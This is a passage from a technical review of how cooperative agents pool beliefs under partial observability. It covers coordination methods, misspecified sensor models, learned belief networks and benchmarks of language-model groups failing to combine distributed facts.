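| relaxed VerifyAC, ε = 0.8 | 25% | 12.5% | −7.55 |
| new method, ε = 0.8, δ = 0.1 | 25% | 12.5% | −7.45 |
| new method, ε = 0.8, δ = 0.05 | 25% | 62.5% | −7.42 |

The new method earns almost as much reward as full sharing with the same amount of communication as VerifyAC. But the rewards span only 0.15, and the reported spread of each figure is about 0.4. The differences are also small because a mismatch does little harm in this task. Two agents that look at the wrong cells learn a bit less, but they don't collide. With ε = 0.8, an agent accepts an action that has only a 20% chance of being the best, and the agents still chose mismatched actions in a quarter of the sessions. The results on a 2 × 2 grid show more clearly how the method works, because two readings of "empty" made a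 different cell the best one to visit next, and only the new method and full sharing chose it.

The amount of computation grows rapidly as agents accumulate unshared data. If each agent holds ten unshared readings, each with two possible values, the third step covers 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million.

### Sending only suggested actions

The method of Asmar and Kochenderfer, in which agents infer each other's beliefs from suggested joint actions, also avoids clashes, because one agent makes the final choice:

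1. Before the task starts, a computer solves a planning problem for each agent, in which that agent sees only its own observations but controls the whole team. It also solves one in which all observations are available.
2. At each step, every agent suggests the joint action that its own plan recommends.
3. The coordinating agent uses these suggestions to rule out possible beliefs of its teammates. If several remain, it uses the one that it has reached by the most routes.
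4. It multiplies this belief by its own, looks up the best action in the plan for shared observations, and tells everyone to carry it out.

At the fork with a 50% prior, each robot's suggestion reveals its reading, so the robots earn 8.0, the same as if they had shared everything. With a 90% prior, both robots suggest going right regardless of their readings, so the suggestions carry no information and the team misses the 0.28 it could have gained.

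The multiplication in the fourth step causes another error because it counts the shared prior twice. If two robots start with a 90% prior on the right branch and both read "left", each believes in the right branch with probability 0.69. Multiplying these beliefs and normalizing gives 0.84, while the correct answer is 0.36. The team would therefore go right even if the coordinator knew both beliefs exactly. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe an exact alternative that reconstructs the observations, but it needs much more memory. In most of their tests, multiplying the beliefs did not lower the reward, but in one version of a task where two agents have to meet on a 2 × 2 grid, it lowered the average reward from 5.8 to 5.3.

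They ran each of their test problems 2,000 times. The average total rewards include:

| problem, with two agents | all observations shared | suggestions only | one agent decides from its own observations | each agent acts on its own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger behind one of two doors | 59.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 | −68.1 |
| pushing boxes with unreliable sensors | 204.3 | 199.8 | 178.8 | 138.5 |
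| Mars rovers, unknown starting point | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 15.3 |
| meeting on a grid of 27 cells | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the last column, each agent plans as if it controlled the whole team but carries out only its own part. In the tiger problem, this earns less reward than never opening a door, which would give about −20. Letting one agent decide for both removes the clashes and raises the reward by about 100, even though the team ignores half of its observations. Using the other half, through the suggestions, adds another 24.

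The suggestions are least useful when the same action is best for many different beliefs. In the box-pushing problem, the coordinator usually reached its limit of 200 possible beliefs for its teammate. When agents instead sent a number identifying the part of their plan they were using, the peak number of beliefs the coordinator had to consider at once averaged about five across runs, and the reward rose to 203.2. In the Mars rover problem, the same change closed the whole gap to full sharing.

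Asmar and Kochenderfer assume that messages are free and perfect, that everyone knows their teammates' plans, and that teammates always follow the final suggestion. They do not prove a bound on the loss compared with full sharing, and name this as future work.

### Learning a policy on pooled beliefs

All these methods start from a known model of the task or a fixed policy. In the work of Zhaikhan and colleagues, agents use adaptive social learning and improve their policies as they go. After each round of belief sharing, an agent treats the state it finds most probable as the true state. It then takes one learning step, updating its estimate of that state's value and making actions that turned out better than expected more likely.

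Treating the best guess as certain makes the proof easier, because each estimate is then either right or wrong. But it discards the agent's uncertainty, so the agent has no reason to gather more information before it acts. The method therefore suits tasks where agents get enough information without seeking it.

Sharing beliefs in a single round saves fewer messages than it appears to, because each learning step also needs many rounds of averaging. The agents learn about one policy while following another, so they must weight each experience by how much more likely the team's joint action would have been under the policy they are learning. This ratio depends on every agent's choice, so they compute it by averaging logarithms with their neighbours.

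If the state changes with a small probability α per step and the agents choose the forgetting factor accordingly, they misjudge the state with a probability roughly proportional to α · ln(1/α). In their proof, Zhaikhan and colleagues let the sum of the learning rates grow in proportion to 1/(α · ln(1/α)), so that agents keep learning when changes are rare. This growth cancels the fall in the error probability, so the bound on the difference between these agents and agents that know the true state stays finite but doesn't go to zero. The bound therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that this difference can become arbitrarily small in slowly changing environments.

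In the simulation, a row of pistons pushes a ball to the left by moving up and down. The hidden state is which piston the ball is above, and each piston is an agent that sees the ball only when it is over that piston or one next to it. The agents' estimates were right most of the time and usually wrong just after the ball had moved. Their rewards were closer to those of agents that knew the ball's position when α, the probability that the state changes in a step, was 0.125 than when it was 0.25. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment doesn't test the rare changes that the theorems are about, because α · ln(1/α) is still 0.26 for the slower ball and 0.35 for the faster one.

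## Learned beliefs, wrong models and groups of language models

The guarantees so far assume that each agent knows how often its sensor errs and, if the state moves, how it moves. Real agents have to guess or learn this. If their models are wrong, a network can become certain of a false state, and further readings only make it more certain. Agents built from neural networks often have no explicit model. Training them to predict the hidden state improves their performance. Groups of language models often fail to combine facts that a single model could use. None of these experiments measures how far the agents' beliefs are from the true posterior.

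### Wrong sensor models

Suppose the state is fixed and the agents update and pool as before, but agent j's readings really follow a distribution fⱼ, which may differ from its likelihood Lⱼ(x | s) for every state s. We can define the misfit of a state s as

v₁ · KL(f₁ ‖ L₁(· | s)) + … + v_K · KL(f_K ‖ L_K(· | s))

where vⱼ is agent j's influence. As Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, explain, every agent's belief concentrates on the state with the smallest misfit. A reading adds ln(Lⱼ(x | r)/Lⱼ(x | s)) to the log-odds of state r against state s. The average of this over fⱼ is the difference between the two states' KL divergences, so the log-odds grow steadily in favour of the state that fits better. If all the models are correct, the true state has a misfit of zero and the group learns it. If they are wrong, a false state may fit better.

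Some errors do no lasting harm. If an agent in the line thinks its sensor is right 99% of the time when the true figure is 80%, it gives each reading more than three times the weight it should. The agent is overconfident, but its log-odds still grow in favour of the truth.

Other errors make an agent certain of something false. Suppose an agent believes that its leak detector raises an alarm 95% of the time if there is a leak and 1% of the time if there isn't. An alarm then adds 4.55 to the log-odds of a leak, and silence subtracts 2.99. If damp sets the detector off 45% of the time when the pipe is sound, neither of the agent's models is right, but the leak model fits the readings better than the no-leak model. The log-odds of a leak therefore rise by 0.41 per reading on average, and the agent becomes certain of a leak that doesn't exist.

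Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides give an example with two agents. Two communities, each with 70% of people vaccinated, use reports of severe cases to judge whether a vaccine works. In both, 40% of severe cases are vaccinated people. Since this is well below 70%, the vaccine works, and it prevents about 71% of severe disease. But the communities differ in what they expect to see:

| | community 1 | community 2 |
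|---|---|---|
| expected share of vaccinated cases if the vaccine works | 30% | 5% |
| expected share if it doesn't | 70% | 80% |
| evidence that it works, from an unvaccinated case | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| evidence that it works, from a vaccinated case | −0.85 | −2.77 |
| average evidence per case | 0.169 | −0.174 |

Community 2 expects near-perfect protection, so it treats each vaccinated case as strong evidence of failure. On its own, it would become certain that the vaccine doesn't work. If the communities pool their beliefs and community 2 has 90% of the influence, both reach this false conclusion, at a rate of 0.14 per step. If community 1 has 90%, both learn the truth at the same rate. With equal influence, their beliefs move toward the false conclusion at only 0.002 per step, and random variation would hide this trend for more than 100,000 steps.

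When the group settles on the false state at 0.14 per step, its drift from an observer with the correct model also grows by about 0.14 nats per step, without limit. But a central observer that used the communities' own models would add 0.169 and −0.174 to get −0.005, and would also decide against the vaccine. Low drift from a central observer therefore guarantees accuracy only if that observer's model is sound.

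Agents with a wrong transition rule forget old evidence too slowly or too quickly. Suppose an isolated agent in the line has read a long run of 1s, and the state then flips. If the agent correctly assumes that the state flips with probability 0.1 per step, it changes its mind after two readings of 0 in a row. If it assumes a probability of 0.01, it needs three. An agent that assumes too many flips discards evidence that is still useful.

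### Agents that also share their interpretations

People tell each other what would count as evidence, as well as what they believe. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides model this by adding a second network for sharing likelihood tables to the one for sharing beliefs. At each step, every agent geometrically pools its neighbours' likelihood tables, pools its neighbours' beliefs, and then updates on its own reading using the pooled table.

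The tables never depend on the readings, so they converge to one common table, the geometric average of the starting tables weighted by each agent's influence in the second network. The group then settles on the state whose entry in the common table best fits the average of all the agents' data, weighted by each agent's influence in the first network.

For the vaccine, this can help or harm:

| what the communities share | more influential on beliefs (90%) | more influential on interpretations (90%) | evidence per step that the vaccine works | conclusion |
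|---|---|---|---|---|
| beliefs | community 2 | – | −0.14 | false |
| beliefs and interpretations | community 2 | community 1 | 0.16 | true |
| beliefs | community 1 | – | 0.14 | true |
| beliefs and interpretations | community 1 | community 2 | −0.12 | false |

In the second row, community 2 still dominates the beliefs, but it now interprets its data by community 1's more moderate standard. Because both communities see the same data here, influence over beliefs doesn't affect the outcome once they share interpretations.

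Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that if every agent starts with the correct model of its own readings under the true state, sharing interpretations can't turn a failure to learn the truth into success. It can do the reverse when agents see different data. Suppose the vaccine works in both communities but less well in community 1, where half the severe cases are vaccinated, than in community 2, where 5% are. Each community's model correctly predicts its own share. If community 1 has 90% of the influence on beliefs and community 2 has 90% of the influence on interpretations, the group comes to expect about 7% of severe cases to be vaccinated if the vaccine works. Community 1's results then look like evidence that the vaccine doesn't work, and the group rejects the truth at a rate of 0.31 per step.

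The model's main limitation is that agents revise their tables only by talking, never by checking them against their readings. A community that expected 5% and kept seeing 50% might well change its standard. The paper leaves this to future work.

### Beliefs that neural networks learn

An agent without a sensor model can learn to predict the hidden state from examples. A designer records the agent's history h and the true state s over many episodes, then trains a network to output a distribution q(s | h) that gives the true state a high probability. The average of −ln q(s | h) is lowest when q is the exact posterior given h. For any other q, the average exceeds this minimum by q's average KL divergence from that posterior. With enough data, a flexible network can therefore approach the belief that a Bayesian filter would compute from the agent's own history.

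Even a perfect network of this kind would drift from the centralised posterior by 0.22 nats on average after one reading, the same as any isolated agent in the line. More training on the agent's own history cannot remove that gap.

Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, trained agents in this way in two stages. In the first, agents move at random while the environment records their histories and the true states. Each agent uses these data to train a conditional variational auto-encoder, a network that generates several possible states from one history by combining it with random numbers. The loss is a bound on −ln q(s | h). In the second stage, the agents learn to act without exchanging messages or seeing the true state. Each chooses actions based on its current observation and the average of its network's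 predictions.

The method earned more reward than two others, whose memory learns only from the reward, in three of four grid worlds, with three random seeds each. In the fourth, only two of ten agents knew which targets were worth more, and the other eight had to infer this from how those two moved. All the agents had moved at random in the training episodes, so their movement carried no information about the targets and the belief model could not learn to use it. This is another case of a wrong model, because the other agents' behaviour had changed since training.

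Pritz and Leung checked the beliefs only by eye, in one task. A treasure lies in one of three corners, and an agent can visit an "oracle" to learn which. Before the visit, the exact posterior would give each corner a probability of about 1/3. The predictions instead centred on a point between the corners, where the treasure never is, although their high variance does indicate that the agent doesn't know the location. After the visit, the predictions separated into three groups, one per corner.

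Huang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, added a prediction task to agents that communicate. Each agent keeps a memory vector, updates it from its observations and its teammates' messages, and can send it to the others. During training only, a second network called a decoder tries to reconstruct the true state from this vector, such as the position of a prey that the agent can't see. The method, BEPAL, penalises the squared error of the reconstruction as well as rewarding success at the task. These are some of the results, where each agent can broadcast to all the others:

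| task | same type of network without the prediction task (TarMAC) | BEPAL |
|---|---|---|
| steps to catch a moving prey | 38.9 | 20.9 |
| success at a busy traffic junction | 19% | 64% |
| success at scoring in simulated football | 31% | 86% |
| reward in a robotic warehouse | 0.04 | 14.1 |

In the paper's transfer test, episodes on a map of the same size end after 40 steps, so the baseline that needed 38.9 steps had probably barely learned to catch the prey. When agents instead passed messages along a graph, the baseline was stronger and the improvement in the same task was smaller, from 32.2 steps to 24.3.

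Huang and colleagues also found that agents did better when their predictions were more accurate. The rank correlation between prediction error and success was −0.54 in one traffic task and −0.94 in football. For the prey task, the paper plots one point per training episode, so part of the correlation there may arise only because prediction and play both improve during training.

Neither paper measures the distance from a true posterior. Huang and colleagues measure the distance from the true state, which depends partly on luck. Training on squared error teaches the network to predict the posterior's average, not the whole distribution. If a prey is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor, the best prediction under squared error is the middle. In *When to Communicate*, where only the reward shapes the beliefs, the eight categories need not correspond to any states, so there is no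 posterior to compare them with. In a small grid world, a researcher could run the exact filter alongside the network and report the drift in nats, but none of these papers does so.

### Language models that each hold part of the facts

Language-model agents face the same problem when each has read different documents or logs. Most tests of agents in this situation use a *hidden profile*, a design that Stasser and Titus introduced in social psychology in 1985. All members of a group share facts that favour a wrong option. Each also holds private facts, and the group can identify the right option only by combining them.

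A simple version shows why this is hard. Suppose four agents choose between two options, the shared facts favour the wrong one by 8 to 1, and each agent has a private fact that favours the right one by 4 to 1. Each agent's belief in the right option is then 1/3. All the facts combined give odds of 4⁴/8 = 32 to 1 for it, a belief of 0.97. If the agents vote or average their beliefs, they choose the wrong option. If they multiply their beliefs, they count the shared facts four times and give the right option a belief of only 0.06. To get 32 to 1, they must divide out the three extra copies of the shared evidence, as a channel filter does.

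*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose a place to shelter. The shared facts make a hill look worst because a mudslide blocks its walking trails. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to the west, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do. So exchanging only their beliefs would not be enough even for perfect reasoners, as in the two-coin example.

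Most of the tasks came from a set of 200 candidates that GPT-4.1 wrote. Li and colleagues kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only their own. The agents discuss for several rounds and then vote, without being told that their facts differ.

Across 15 models, groups answered correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single model given all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67% in a group and 98% alone. Larger models and models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups. Human groups also did worse than people given all the facts, scoring 38.5% after discussion compared with 60.4% on three of the tasks.

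These models date from 2025, but the problem has persisted. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-v4-Pro solved 43% of the tasks when its agents spoke in a fixed order, and 95% when it worked alone with all the facts.

### How the groups fail

Many groups repeated the shared facts and agreed before anyone had mentioned the private ones. More discussion didn't reliably help. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups improved from 11% after five rounds to 23% after 15, then fell to 13% after 20. Larger groups also tended to do worse. The average score was 51% with three agents, 32% with four and 2% with seven, although groups of different sizes had different tasks.

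To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 tasks:

| discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 4% | 17% |
| an extra agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| agents follow a short protocol | 80% | 73% |
| every agent's first message contains all its facts | 93% | 98% |

Under the protocol, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then sums up the evidence and votes. The agents nearly always succeed once all the facts are shared, so the failures in these tasks come from incomplete sharing.

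Simpler remedies had mixed results. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised their score on three tasks from about 20% to only 47%. Making one of four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23% to 49%, but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%.

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the input of 30 programming-style problems, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list, among two to 100 agents. DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three models tested, succeeded 37% of the time overall. Its success rate was 62% on problems where one agent can collect partial results, but 12% on problems where every agent needs all the data, and zero on the latter with 50 or more agents. Splitting the input between just two GPT-OSS-120B agents cut the success rate by 15% to 49% relative to a single agent with the whole input.

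Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange enough information but can't combine it. Their main evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.1 got a partial score of 88% on the easiest problems, but only 62% of its answers were exactly right. For these problems, though, the partial score counts answers that are close to correct, so it doesn't show which data an agent had received. The two diagnoses are still compatible, because in HiddenBench a few facts rule out the wrong options, while sorting a long list requires an exact calculation that uses every item.

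### What helps

Babu and colleagues steer the discussion with a separate controller. After every message, each agent reports a probability for each option. The controller chooses what happens next based on these reports and on estimates of how much new evidence the last message added. If the group is confident but has heard little new evidence, the controller asks the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading option. If the messages are repetitive, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a fact that nobody has mentioned.

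Across 12 models, groups steered by the best controller averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% for groups that spoke in a fixed order and about 70% for single models with all the facts. Choosing at random among the actions the method rated acceptable did nearly as well, which suggests that the gain comes mainly from asking for unshared facts at all. The controller requires extra computation because it tries out every possible action before choosing one.

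Steered groups can beat a single model that has all the facts because that model may overlook some of them. No group can beat the centralised posterior on average, so the single model is a weaker benchmark than the posterior.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to collaborate in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. The agents must find the best of four options in a table of ratings, but each sees only some of the ratings. Because the table is small, a program can compute the exact probability that each option is best, given what an agent has seen and heard. A message earns a reward for raising the computed probability of the correct option for its listeners. For example, raising it from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates earns two bits. Repeating a known rating earns nothing, and inventing one is penalized.

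The training carried over to other tasks, but the gains were modest. On HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B improved from 64% to 75%, while training that rewarded only the team's final answer reached 67%. Agents revealed 74% of their private facts instead of 69%, and ignored teammates less often. Across three models and three tasks, however, they withheld information in about 19% of conversations both before and after training.

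Scores from different papers are not comparable. Before training, groups of Qwen3-8B models scored 64% in Chen and colleagues' tests but 15% in Babu and colleagues' tests. This difference is larger than the one training made.

### Right answers and right beliefs

All these benchmarks score answers rather than probabilities, so a group that gives the right option a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 0.97. The 30.1% on HiddenBench therefore can't be converted into an average drift from the posterior.

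Stated probabilities don't guarantee a correct pooled posterior either. Babu and colleagues don't assume that their agents report calibrated posteriors. Even calibration, which means that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, wouldn't be enough. If two states are equally likely, an agent that always reports 50% is calibrated but gives no information about which one is true. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) points out that pooling requires the exact probability that each agent's evidence implies. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) multiplies language models' probabilities to estimate the pooled posterior, but notes that overlapping training data can break the conditional independence that this requires.

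The reward that Chen and colleagues use comes closest to measuring drift. If the team's combined ratings determine which option is best, the centralised posterior gives that option a probability of 1. For an agent that reasons perfectly from what it has received, the drift in bits is then −log₂ of the probability that the program computes for that option. But that probability is the belief the agent ought to hold. The language model itself outputs only the option it would choose and the total rating it calculates for each one.
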